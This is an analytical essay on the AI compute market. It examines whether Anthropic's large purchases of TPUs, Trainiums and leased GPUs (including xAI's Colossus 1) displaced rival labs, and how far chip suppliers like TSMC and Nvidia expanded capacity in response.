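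Newer figures suggest that the world total is growing more slowly than it does in Epoch's example. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth of world compute at 2.6 times a year, and Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With 2.6 in place of 3, the labs reach the limit much sooner:

| Year | Share of total at start (world grows 3x) | Share of additions | Share of total at start (world grows 2.6x) | Share of additions |
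|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 31% | 58% |
| 3 | 36% | 53% | 47% | 89% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% | 73% | more than 100% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% | – | – |

A figure above 100% means that the labs would have to buy every new chip and also take over machines that others were already using. They probably won't reach that point on this schedule, because fourfold growth may be too high an estimate for the two labs combined. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing only threefold, though spending is an imperfect guide to compute because the price of a chip-hour changes. OpenAI's own plans for 2027 also imply slower growth in power than it had in 2024 and 2025.

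### What happens to the rivals' part of the loss

As other buyers leave, rivals make up more of the market, and more of each new order comes from compute they would have bought. The table below uses the formula for the displaced share to show roughly how much more. It keeps the earlier one-gigawatt example (a supply elasticity of 0.2, and demand elasticities of 0.4 for rivals and 1.0 for everyone else) and changes only the rivals' share of other purchases.

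| Rivals' share of other purchases | Supply grows by | Rivals lose | Everyone else loses | Rivals' part of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.20 GW | 0.12 GW | 0.69 GW | 15% |
| 50% | 0.22 GW | 0.22 GW | 0.56 GW | 29% |
| 70% | 0.26 GW | 0.36 GW | 0.38 GW | 48% |
| 90% | 0.30 GW | 0.55 GW | 0.15 GW | 78% |

If the labs at Google, Meta and SpaceX together take 20% of new compute, on top of Patel's shares for OpenAI and Anthropic, a newcomer's rivals would make half of all purchases in 2026 and 60–70% in 2027. Based on the table, their share of the loss would then rise from 29% to between 38% and 48%. The 20% is a guess, since nobody has published how much of 2026's new compute those three labs are getting.

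The real increase may be steeper, because the most price-sensitive buyers leave first. Those who remain, such as Meta's ad business, will pay a lot to keep their chips. If the remaining buyers have an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1.0, rivals with 70% of purchases bear 65% of the loss instead of 48%.

Once frontier labs buy nearly all the chips, a new lab can get more only if its rivals get fewer or manufacturers produce more. Epoch AI calculates that if the labs kept quadrupling their compute after that, world spending on AI chips and data centers would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

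## Has Anthropic's buying taken compute from rival labs?

No other lab founded on safety grounds has bought nearly as much compute as Anthropic, so its record is the best evidence of how such a lab affects its rivals. Two of its suppliers, Google and SpaceX, also run frontier labs, so Anthropic's deals with them are the most likely to have taken compute from a rival. In early 2026, Anthropic itself missed out on capacity because OpenAI had signed for it first.

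### From small customer to one of the two biggest

Anthropic's cloud bill in 2024 was just over 40% of OpenAI's. OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year, so if the two labs' compute was in the same proportion, Anthropic had about 170,000. That was only 2–3% of all the AI compute chipmakers had sold by then, but a lot compared with a single rival's share. The real number may be higher, because the same method gives about 700,000 for the end of 2025, when Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had a million or more. Around 500,000 of those were at Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana filled with Trainium2 chips.

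Anthropic has since caught up with OpenAI. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel expects both labs to end 2026 with more than 5 gigawatts of compute.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 170,000 H100-equivalents (inferred from its cloud bill) | 0.6 GW, about 400,000 H100-equivalents |
| End of 2025 | about 1.4 GW, at least 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.9 GW, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents |
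| March 2026 | 2–2.5 GW | 2–2.5 GW |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | above 5 GW | above 5 GW |

Anthropic paid about $3 billion for compute in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.6 billion in the second. In the third it paid $9.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

Anthropic listed commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion in its October prospectus, but the version it amended on November 10 lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion within a year of September 30, 2026. At Patel's price of $10 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt, $70.7 billion would rent 5 to 7 gigawatts for a year, though some of Anthropic's suppliers charge more.

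The table lists Anthropic's main agreements since late 2025. Most appear in Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, and *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes the one with AMD. The last column names a rival that also uses the seller's chips.

| Date | Seller | Quantity | First capacity | Rival that might have used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | up to 1 million TPUs, well over 1 GW | 2026 | Google DeepMind |
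| November 2025 | Microsoft | $30 billion at first, now at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Amazon | up to 5 GW | nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | 2027 | Google DeepMind |
| May to October 2026 | SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 | xAI |
| 2026 | AMD | up to 2 GW | 2027 | no obvious one |

### The 2025 TPU deal

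On October 23, 2025, Anthropic and Google announced that Anthropic would get access to up to a million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic had been renting from Google since 2023, but this was its largest TPU expansion so far. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) and a matching statement from Google Cloud (2025) discuss price, performance and customer demand. Neither mentions Google DeepMind or identifies who would otherwise have used the chips.

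Patel used supply chain data to piece together the only detailed account of what happened behind the announcement. Early in the third quarter of 2025, Google raised its TPU orders at TSMC several times within six weeks. The increase was so sudden that Google had to explain it to TSMC. Much of the increase was for Anthropic. The two main people on Anthropic's compute team had come from Google, and Patel thinks they saw the coming shortage before Google's managers did.

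Those managers had little reason to order the extra chips for their own lab, because Gemini, Google's family of models, earned almost nothing for most of that year. If Patel is right, TSMC probably made TPUs for this deal that it wouldn't otherwise have made.

More TPUs don't necessarily mean more accelerators, though. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that a million of these TPUs need about 73,000 N3 wafers, a little under 5% of what TSMC would ship in a year at its late-2025 rate. If TSMC was going to fill its N3 lines anyway, another customer went without those wafers. That customer may have been a phone maker or Nvidia. If it was Nvidia, some of the lost chips would have gone to OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

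The sale to Anthropic may have hurt DeepMind a few months later. Google released Gemini 3 and an image generator called Nano Banana, its user numbers jumped, and by the fourth quarter Gemini's annualized revenue was $5 billion. TSMC then offered Google an extra 5–10% for 2026, which was almost certainly less than Anthropic had taken. For 5–10% to equal a million TPUs, Google's existing order would have had to be 10 to 20 million chips, and even 10 million would use nearly half of TSMC's N3 wafers. According to Patel, people at DeepMind thought the sale was insane.

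DeepMind didn't necessarily lose a million TPUs. Without Anthropic, Google wouldn't have placed the summer order, and TSMC would have had 73,000 more wafers to sell. Patel says Nvidia kept asking for more around then, so it might well have bought them before Google came back. In that case, DeepMind would have been just as short of chips, and Nvidia's customers would have had more. DeepMind lost compute only if TSMC would still have had some of those wafers to sell late in the year, and nobody outside TSMC knows whether it would.

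### Google's researchers in the queue

Google's researchers have been short of TPUs since then. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) says they have to wait in line while Google sells chips to companies such as Anthropic and Meta. The copy of the article at Advisor Perspectives (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who say researchers sometimes feel they are losing compute to paying customers. Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its top priorities.

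These complaints show that DeepMind, like every frontier lab, wants more compute than it gets, but not how much more it would have without Anthropic. Google's search and cloud businesses and its other cloud customers want the same chips. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* connects the shortage to researchers leaving the company, which would hurt DeepMind, but everyone who uses TPUs contributes to the shortage, not only Anthropic.

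Patel thinks Google blundered by selling the chips before it understood what they were worth. That may be true of the 2025 deal, but Google knew TPUs were scarce in April 2026, when it agreed to supply Anthropic with another 5 gigawatts from 2027. Anthropic also expects to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute for 2028 to 2031.

Google has reasons to keep selling compute to Anthropic. As a major investor in Anthropic, it benefits when Anthropic grows. Asked why he sold compute to a competitor of Gemini, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said it followed naturally from Google being a "platform company." SemiAnalysis thinks Kurian has probably since won even more control over who gets Google's compute. Google also had more time to order chips for both labs with the later deals. So if DeepMind has fewer TPUs in 2027 because of Anthropic, it will be because Google's management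 preferred the revenue from Anthropic, not because Anthropic secured TSMC's manufacturing capacity first.

Google can also use some of that money to replace the compute it sold. From October 2026 to June 2029, it is renting about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. The Next Web reports that Google called this bridge capacity for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses. If the GPUs are GB300s, they amount to about 0.23 gigawatts, perhaps a fifth of what Anthropic got in the 2025 deal. The rental costs Google about $11 billion a year, which is less than Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, which average $16.5 billion a year by Sean's calculation.

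These rented GPUs make up for part of any compute DeepMind lost, if Google would otherwise have run Gemini Enterprise on TPUs. But they came from the company that owns xAI, so xAI, which is also a rival of Anthropic's, may have lost that compute instead.

### The lease of Colossus 1

The clearest transfer of compute from a rival to Anthropic is the lease of Colossus 1, xAI's older data center in Memphis. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within the month. The deal required no new hardware from suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, made up nearly half of xAI's compute.

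xAI probably wouldn't have trained its next models on them. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Fortune (2026) similarly describes SpaceX as renting out compute it wasn't using.

No rival lost anything if the machines Anthropic rents from SpaceX would otherwise have stayed idle, but they probably wouldn't have stayed idle for long. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if Anthropic left, it could easily rent the capacity to other customers "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity," or use it for its own models.

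Both Musk and SpaceX had reasons to describe the deal as they did. Musk was explaining why he had leased a data center to a company he had called "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year. SpaceX was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic and therefore didn't have to publish the contracts. Still, SpaceX's claim looks right, since it signed its deal with Google within weeks. If Anthropic hadn't taken Colossus 1, Google or OpenAI might have. In that case, the rival that lost compute was the company that would have leased the data center instead, and xAI would have given up the same machines either way.

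Musk also said he had spent time with Anthropic's staff and that "no one set off my evil detector." If he meant this, Anthropic's reputation may have got it chips that he would have refused another lab. Patel's simpler explanation is that SpaceX sold to the highest bidder.

### What SpaceX gave up, and what it was paid

By June, the deal had grown beyond Colossus 1, and Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites. By October, the companies had agreed to raise the payment to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

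$3.1 billion a month is about $37 billion a year. SpaceX has charged $25 million to $40 million per megawatt per year, so this would pay for 0.9 to 1.5 gigawatts. Colossus 1 provides only 0.3 gigawatts. At least some of the rest comes from Colossus 2, where xAI trains its models, so Musk's reason for giving up Colossus 1 doesn't apply to it. This part of the deal could have taken training compute from xAI. However, Patel says SpaceX is building a lot of compute that it will probably lease to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic doesn't take compute from xAI when it rents machines that SpaceX built for tenants.

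xAI can also get its machines back fairly soon. The two agreements run without a way out until January and March 2027, and after that either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. If xAI decides by early 2027 that the chips are worth more to it than Anthropic's rent, it will have gone without Colossus 1 for about a year. A five-year lease would have cost it much more. The exit also works the other way, and Parekh reported in November that Anthropic had already handed some chips back.

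One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. Even the original rent of $15 billion a year was more than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025. At about $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 0.3 gigawatts of new capacity. SpaceX could therefore use a single year's rent to replace Colossus 1 with a site that draws as much power and has newer, faster chips.

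SpaceX may not spend the rent on more compute. It was already planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than four times the size of Colossus 1. It also has rockets to pay for, and it was about to raise some $75 billion by selling shares. With that much money available, SpaceX may be limited by how many chips it can get, so the rent might not add to its compute in the short run. The lease did make SpaceX more attractive to investors, since it provided immediate income from buildings the company already had.

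### When OpenAI signed first

In early 2026, Anthropic itself couldn't get enough compute. OpenAI had spent the previous year signing contracts, mostly for five years, with almost anyone who could offer capacity. Its suppliers included Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nscale, and even SoftBank Energy, which according to Patel had never built a data center. Anthropic had deliberately signed for less than it thought it could use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short.

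Then Anthropic's sales grew rapidly. In March, Patel estimated that if Anthropic kept adding $6 billion of annualized revenue every month for ten months, serving the new customers would take about $40 billion a year of extra compute. At $10 billion per gigawatt, that is 4 gigawatts, without any increase in compute for training. Anthropic had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts at the time.

Anthropic was used to renting from Amazon and Google, but Patel said it would now have to use lower-quality providers it would previously have avoided. It would also have to pay more, either through higher rents for machines available at short notice or by sharing revenue with cloud companies that ran its models.

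Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, even though its revenue grew by almost half. Anthropic would have broken even if its $5 billion of short-term compute had been about 11% cheaper.

But Anthropic did get the compute. In March, Patel thought it would be very hard but possible for Anthropic to get well above 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. A few months later, he expected both labs to pass 5. Being late cost Anthropic a lot of money and left it short of compute for some months, but apparently did not leave it several gigawatts short for several years.

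Anthropic's own decisions also contributed to the shortage, since it could have signed contracts like OpenAI's in 2025 and chose not to. Some of OpenAI's capacity might not have existed without OpenAI's contracts. If SoftBank Energy built its data centers because OpenAI had promised to use them, OpenAI didn't take those data centers from anyone, although it may have taken the chips inside them.

A rival that falls behind in the queue for compute can catch up only if it has the money. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by the spring, so it could afford SpaceX's prices. xAI was earning less from its chips, and its owner, SpaceX, rented out its machines. OpenAI had taken capacity that Anthropic later needed, and Anthropic made up for it partly by renting from xAI. OpenAI's early contracts may therefore have reduced xAI's compute more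 than Anthropic's.

### Amazon and Microsoft

Most of Anthropic's compute has come from cloud companies whose own models aren't yet serious competitors. The rival most likely to have lost compute to these purchases is another customer of the same cloud company, usually OpenAI.

For most of Anthropic's history, OpenAI hardly competed with it for Amazon's compute. OpenAI first agreed to rent from Amazon in November 2025, probably too late to have claimed much of the half million H100-equivalents of Trainium2 that Project Rainier had by the end of that year. But those chips needed advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were using nearly all of the packaging at the start of 2025. Rainier may therefore have left fewer chips for Nvidia's customers, including OpenAI, though they would have shared the shortfall with many companies that weren't frontier labs.

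Since then the two labs have competed directly for Amazon's capacity. OpenAI expanded its agreement with Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic signed one for up to 5 gigawatts two months later. Anthropic's agreement could take machines that Amazon would otherwise have offered to OpenAI, but it could equally have led Amazon to order more chips.

Microsoft has supplied OpenAI for much longer than it has supplied Anthropic, whose contract began in November 2026. The contract's minimum averages about $6.7 billion a year, enough for roughly half a gigawatt. Anthropic can cancel any part that Microsoft hasn't delivered. In October, Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. If Microsoft has to choose which lab gets the late machines first, OpenAI and Anthropic will be competing for the same ones. Neither lab has reported losing capacity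 to the other in this way.

OpenAI has continued to expand. It is planning a 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia for 2028 and hopes to start on a 10-gigawatt one in Ohio. Anthropic's purchases haven't stopped OpenAI from making large plans, though they may affect how soon it gets the chips to fill these data centers.

### Newer labs

Other young labs have bought far less. Reflection, which develops open-weight models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for GB300 chips and other hardware in Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That monthly payment is about 5% of Anthropic's to SpaceX, and would be enough to rent 45 to 72 megawatts at SpaceX's usual prices.

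Reflection's chips are in the data center where xAI trains its own models. A small lab's purchase can therefore directly reduce a frontier lab's supply, though by too little to matter much. Either company can end Reflection's deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

Thinking Machines' order is much larger. It covers a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, due from early 2027, and is nearly as big as the TPU deal Anthropic signed in 2025, more than four years after its founding.

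## Does a lab's demand bring new capacity into being?

A lab seldom orders directly from a chip factory. When it contracts for a gigawatt of computing capacity, its demand reaches TSMC and the memory makers only through the orders of cloud companies and chip designers, and each company in the chain must decide how much to risk on the lab's success. Suppliers already know that people want chips, because accelerators have been scarce for most of the time since 2023, but they need to know who will pay for a new factory if demand fails after they build it.

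### From the contract to the factory

The lab takes the first risk, because it owes rent for years even if its customers leave. But a young company's promise to pay does little to reassure lenders. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. Larger companies that profit from its growth have therefore guaranteed part of what it owes.

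The $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's TPUs, which Epoch AI describes in detail, depends on a guarantee from Broadcom, the company that develops TPUs with Google. The investors fall into three groups:

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
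| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If that happened with the whole loan outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 investors would receive the $20 billion, Broadcom would pay them the missing $10 billion, and the B investors would lose everything. If the racks were worthless, Broadcom would pay up to its reported limit of $29 billion. Investors are unlikely to lend much before the equipment arrives, because they release the money in about 16 stages as racks are delivered. Broadcom's exposure also falls as Anthropic pays rent.

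The guarantee made the loan modestly cheaper. If the A2 investors had demanded the same 8.5% as the B investors, interest would have been $660 million a year higher, or about 2% of the sum borrowed. This overstates the guarantee's value, since the B investors also wanted compensation for being repaid last. Anthropic could probably have afforded the difference, but it is less certain that anyone would have lent it another $24 billion on those terms.

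Google fills Broadcom's role for the buildings. Investors lent the $15.2 billion for Fluidstack's five data centers before construction began, relying on the rent Fluidstack would pay once the buildings were finished. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has to complete the buildings at its own risk. Fluidstack then pays rent for at least ten years. If it stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt.

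These buildings are the clearest case of a lab's contract leading to new capacity, because lenders lent against the lease. But the developers already controlled the sites and much of the scarce power supply, so another tenant might well have signed for some of the same sites a few months later.

Chip designers take on the next part of the risk. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the frontier labs were growing faster than their credit could support. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in them and agreed with six investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, to set up financing platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Nvidia will also back the credit behind nearly 2 gigawatts of compute for one frontier lab, which Kress didn't name. Its support for an OpenAI campus in Ohio could reach $105 billion, according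 to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*.

Nvidia also helps neoclouds that have no big tenant. Banks usually want one customer to sign a multi-year contract for an entire data center before they will lend. Nvidia now promises to pay for part of the capacity if nobody else does, which guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue. In exchange, Nvidia gets a share of what the neocloud earns above that minimum.

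Kress said the risk was limited because Nvidia's chips can go to another customer if one fails. That reasoning holds if a single lab runs out of money. But if demand for AI fell everywhere at once, no other customer would take the chips at close to the same price, and Nvidia would have to honor these guarantees while also paying for parts it no longer needed.

Those parts are its largest commitment. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* puts its supply-related commitments at $95.2 billion in January 2026. They had grown to $279 billion by the summer and, as Shilov reports, to $390 billion by November. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia spent about $29 billion on producing what it sold, so $390 billion would pay for more than three years of production at that rate. (It will last less long than that if Nvidia keeps growing.)

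A fourfold increase in Nvidia's commitments can overstate the increase in chips, because commitments also grow when prices rise. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, reports that most of the August total came from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Memory prices had been rising so steeply that Nvidia announced price increases of its own for early 2027, even though Huang had said in April that it doesn't change its prices when demand is higher. A commitment can also reserve output that a supplier was going to produce anyway, in which case Nvidia gets the memory instead of Google or AMD.

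In one case, a contract is explicitly tied to new factory capacity. In November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the layered boards on which packaged chips sit. Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have all the extra capacity ready in the third quarter of 2028. If AI demand collapses in 2027, money will have been spent on a substrate plant that Nvidia doesn't need, and a multiyear agreement presumably makes Nvidia bear more of that loss than an ordinary purchase order would.

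TSMC keeps more of the risk. Its customers place binding orders, but a factory has to earn money long after those orders end. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while phones brought in 21%, so phone makers couldn't fill its factories if the AI companies left.

Epoch AI reports that some customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and tools. Such an offer removes a memory maker's main reason to hold back, the fear of borrowing for a factory that opens during a glut. But the tools still need a finished clean room, which the offer can't provide, and the customer would probably expect first claim on the output. If a rival paid for a line, a new lab might not be able to buy the extra memory.

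### How far supply has responded

Packaging shows how quickly suppliers can expand when the job is fairly simple. The middle of the published estimates puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, which would be about seven times its level three years earlier. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that packaging and HBM had long been specialties, and that TSMC now expands packaging at the same rate as processor production. Two packaging contractors, Amkor and SPIL, are also adding capacity for Nvidia.

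TSMC is building factories for processors too. It expects to spend a record $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026. 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, from the company's October call, that it has nearly 25 construction projects under way around the world. It plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. Customers wanted more N3 wafers, so it now plans another N3 factory in Tainan, which should begin mass production in the first half of 2028. It will also open its second Arizona factory earlier than planned, in the third quarter of 2027.

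A lab's supporters or critics would cite a factory like the one in Tainan as a response to its demand. TSMC decided to build the factory because it had more orders than it could fill, partly because of purchases by Anthropic, along with those by OpenAI, Google, Meta and everyone else. The factory won't produce anything until about two years after Anthropic began signing contracts for several gigawatts at a time.

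### Why suppliers didn't build sooner

TSMC was slow to increase its spending in response to the AI boom. It spent about $36 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, then cut that to about $30 billion in each of the next two years. Its spending didn't pass the 2022 level until 2025, when it reached about $41 billion. A factory takes two to three years to build, so the wafer shortage of 2026 is partly a result of those cuts.

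The cuts looked sensible at the time. Phone and PC sales had slumped, and even in 2024 the four big AI chip designers used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers. A company that built capacity for AI alone in 2023 would have been betting on customers who accounted for very little of its sales. Memory makers had more reason to be cautious because they had just lost money.

Caution also compounds along the supply chain. In Dylan Patel's account, each company plans for a little less than its customer asks for. If the cloud company, the chip designer, TSMC and the equipment maker each planned for 10% less (an invented figure), the equipment maker would prepare for only 66% (0.9⁴) of what the lab wanted. A binding commitment avoids some of this loss, because a supplier has no reason to plan for less when the customer must pay for the full order anyway.

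In October 2026 TSMC raised its forecast for the year's sales growth from slightly over 40% to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports. Most of a year's spending goes on buildings and machines that TSMC ordered earlier, and by October it can't do much to change that, so the unchanged budget is weaker evidence of reluctance to expand than it looks.

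The budget for 2027 will be more informative. TSMC hasn't announced it, but the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey of analysts is $75 billion, 21% above the middle of this year's range. Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. TSMC could afford any of these. According to 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026), TSMC spent $13.8 billion on new capacity and equipment in the third quarter, when its net profit was 51.1% of its $46.7 billion in sales, or almost $24 billion. If TSMC builds less than its customers want, the reason is its judgment of the risk or the time it takes to build, rather than a shortage of cash.

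Competition may make TSMC more willing to add capacity. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts on the same call that the company does not intend to leave business to others. TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, though Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such plant itself.

### Is the growth in TPUs and Trainiums "100% Anthropic"?

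In April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang why large labs were moving to other companies' chips if Nvidia's were the best value. Huang answered that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend." He said TPUs and Trainiums would not have grown at all without Anthropic, and he called the growth of each "100% Anthropic." If that were true, demand from one safety-focused lab would have brought two families of accelerators to their present scale.

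Huang's claim can't be literally true of TPUs. Google runs most of its own AI on them and has wanted more than it could get since late 2025, and Meta has also become a customer. Huang may be closer to the truth about TPUs sold to outsiders, where Anthropic was by far the biggest early buyer. He also had a commercial reason to present Anthropic as a special case, since investors were worried that Nvidia's other customers would follow it.

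His claim about Trainium is more plausible. Amazon has no frontier model comparable to Gemini, and it filled Project Rainier with Trainium chips for Anthropic. Amazon's other customers seem to prefer Nvidia. Amazon is adding 2 million more Nvidia GPUs between summer 2026 and mid-2028, and Huang says most of the Nvidia chips in its data centers serve outside customers. OpenAI's agreement with Amazon may be changing this, so "100%" is probably out of date even for Trainium.

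Huang thinks Anthropic chose TPUs and Trainiums because of money. Google and Amazon invested heavily in it early on, and in return it used their compute. Huang says his mistake was not understanding that a lab like Anthropic had no other way to raise such sums, since no venture capital firm would put in $5 billion to $10 billion. He adds that Nvidia wasn't in a position to invest that much then. If Nvidia had invested, Anthropic would presumably have bought GPUs, Nvidia would have ordered more wafers, and Google and Amazon would have ordered fewer. So Anthropic could be responsible for most of the growth in TPUs and Trainiums without having added much to the world's total number of accelerators.

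A second or third line of chips doesn't automatically add supply when all of them need the same wafers and memory, but it can help a little. Intel packages some of Google's and Amazon's chips in factories that Nvidia's main products don't use. And a memory maker that worries about depending on Nvidia may be more willing to expand if it also has commitments from Google and Broadcom.

A lab can also get more hardware for its money by buying custom chips, assuming the designs are as good as Nvidia's. Huang puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 70% and that of companies that make custom chips at about 65%. A dollar spent on Nvidia's chips then pays for 30 cents of parts and manufacturing, and a dollar spent on custom chips pays for 35 cents, which is 17% more. Nvidia's latest reported margin is closer to 75%, which would raise the difference to about 40%. When wafers are short, though, the extra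 hardware still has to come out of another buyer's allotment.

### Would the same orders have come without Anthropic?

Suppliers have clearly added capacity in response to the overall demand for AI. It is much harder to tell whether they have added any because of a single lab. Without Anthropic, for example, its customers and investors might have gone to OpenAI or Google, which would then have placed similar orders.

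Anthropic's demand came too late to add much to the wafers and memory that reached the market in 2026. Most of that supply came from factories that suppliers had decided on by 2023 or 2024, when Anthropic was still a small customer. Huang says he was telling suppliers about the coming demand five years ago, and that Micron invested heavily in memory because it believed him. An investment like that depended on Nvidia's forecast for the whole industry, made when Anthropic had barely been founded. Anthropic's large contracts came early enough to influence packaging and data centers in 2026, but their effect on chip factories can't show up much before 2028.

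Customers already want more than suppliers can make, which also limits how much capacity one lab's demand can add in the short run. In August, Nvidia said its customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double in the next fiscal year, which ends in January 2028. It expected growth of only about 70% because it couldn't get enough parts. If its sales this year are 100, customers want 200 next year and Nvidia can deliver 170. Nvidia would still sell everything it could make if it lost a lab that accounted for less than 30 of the 200, or 15% of forecast demand. Some customers probably exaggerate their needs in a shortage, so the true margin may be smaller, but a startup's one-gigawatt order would still fall far below it.

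In that year, a new lab's demand affects who gets Nvidia's chips but has almost no effect on how many are made. The lab can affect supply in later years by convincing suppliers that the shortage will last, or by making a commitment that reduces the risk of building a factory. If suppliers already have a long queue of buyers, such a commitment will be more useful to them than evidence that one more buyer wants chips.

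#### Customers

Anthropic's revenue grew too quickly for most of the growth to have come from customers leaving OpenAI. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026, an increase of about $38 billion in five months. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion in February. There was no mass switch from OpenAI to Anthropic, and even if every OpenAI customer had switched that month, it would have explained only about two-thirds of the increase.

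Most of the money must therefore have been new spending on AI, or at least new spending on frontier labs. That doesn't show that Anthropic caused the new spending. A company that had never paid for AI before 2026 and then bought Claude would count as a new customer, but it might have bought OpenAI's or Google's model in the same month if Claude hadn't existed. The answer depends on these customers' second choice, which revenue figures don't show.

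For many of Anthropic's customers, the second choice was probably another leading lab. The study of OpenRouter found that people who leave one proprietary model mostly move to another, which OpenRouter's users can do by changing a line of code. Switching is often nearly as easy for large companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models, and at least two of them also sell a rival's, so a customer can change labs without changing supplier. A business that has built tools and habits around Claude would switch less readily, but without Anthropic it would have built them around something else.

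The best counterargument is that a rival might not have had an equally useful product yet. If Claude persuaded companies to start paying for AI that writes software, and OpenAI or Google needed another few months to match it, that demand would have come a few months later without Anthropic. Even a short delay matters. At Dylan Patel's forecast of 30 gigawatts in 2026, the industry adds 2.5 gigawatts a month. A lab that brought the entire industry's expansion forward by two months would have added about 5 gigawatts to the world's compute, roughly as much as Anthropic expects to use at the end of the year. Nobody has estimated by how many months, if any, Anthropic has brought demand forward, and because factories have long lead times, earlier demand doesn't produce earlier chips right away.

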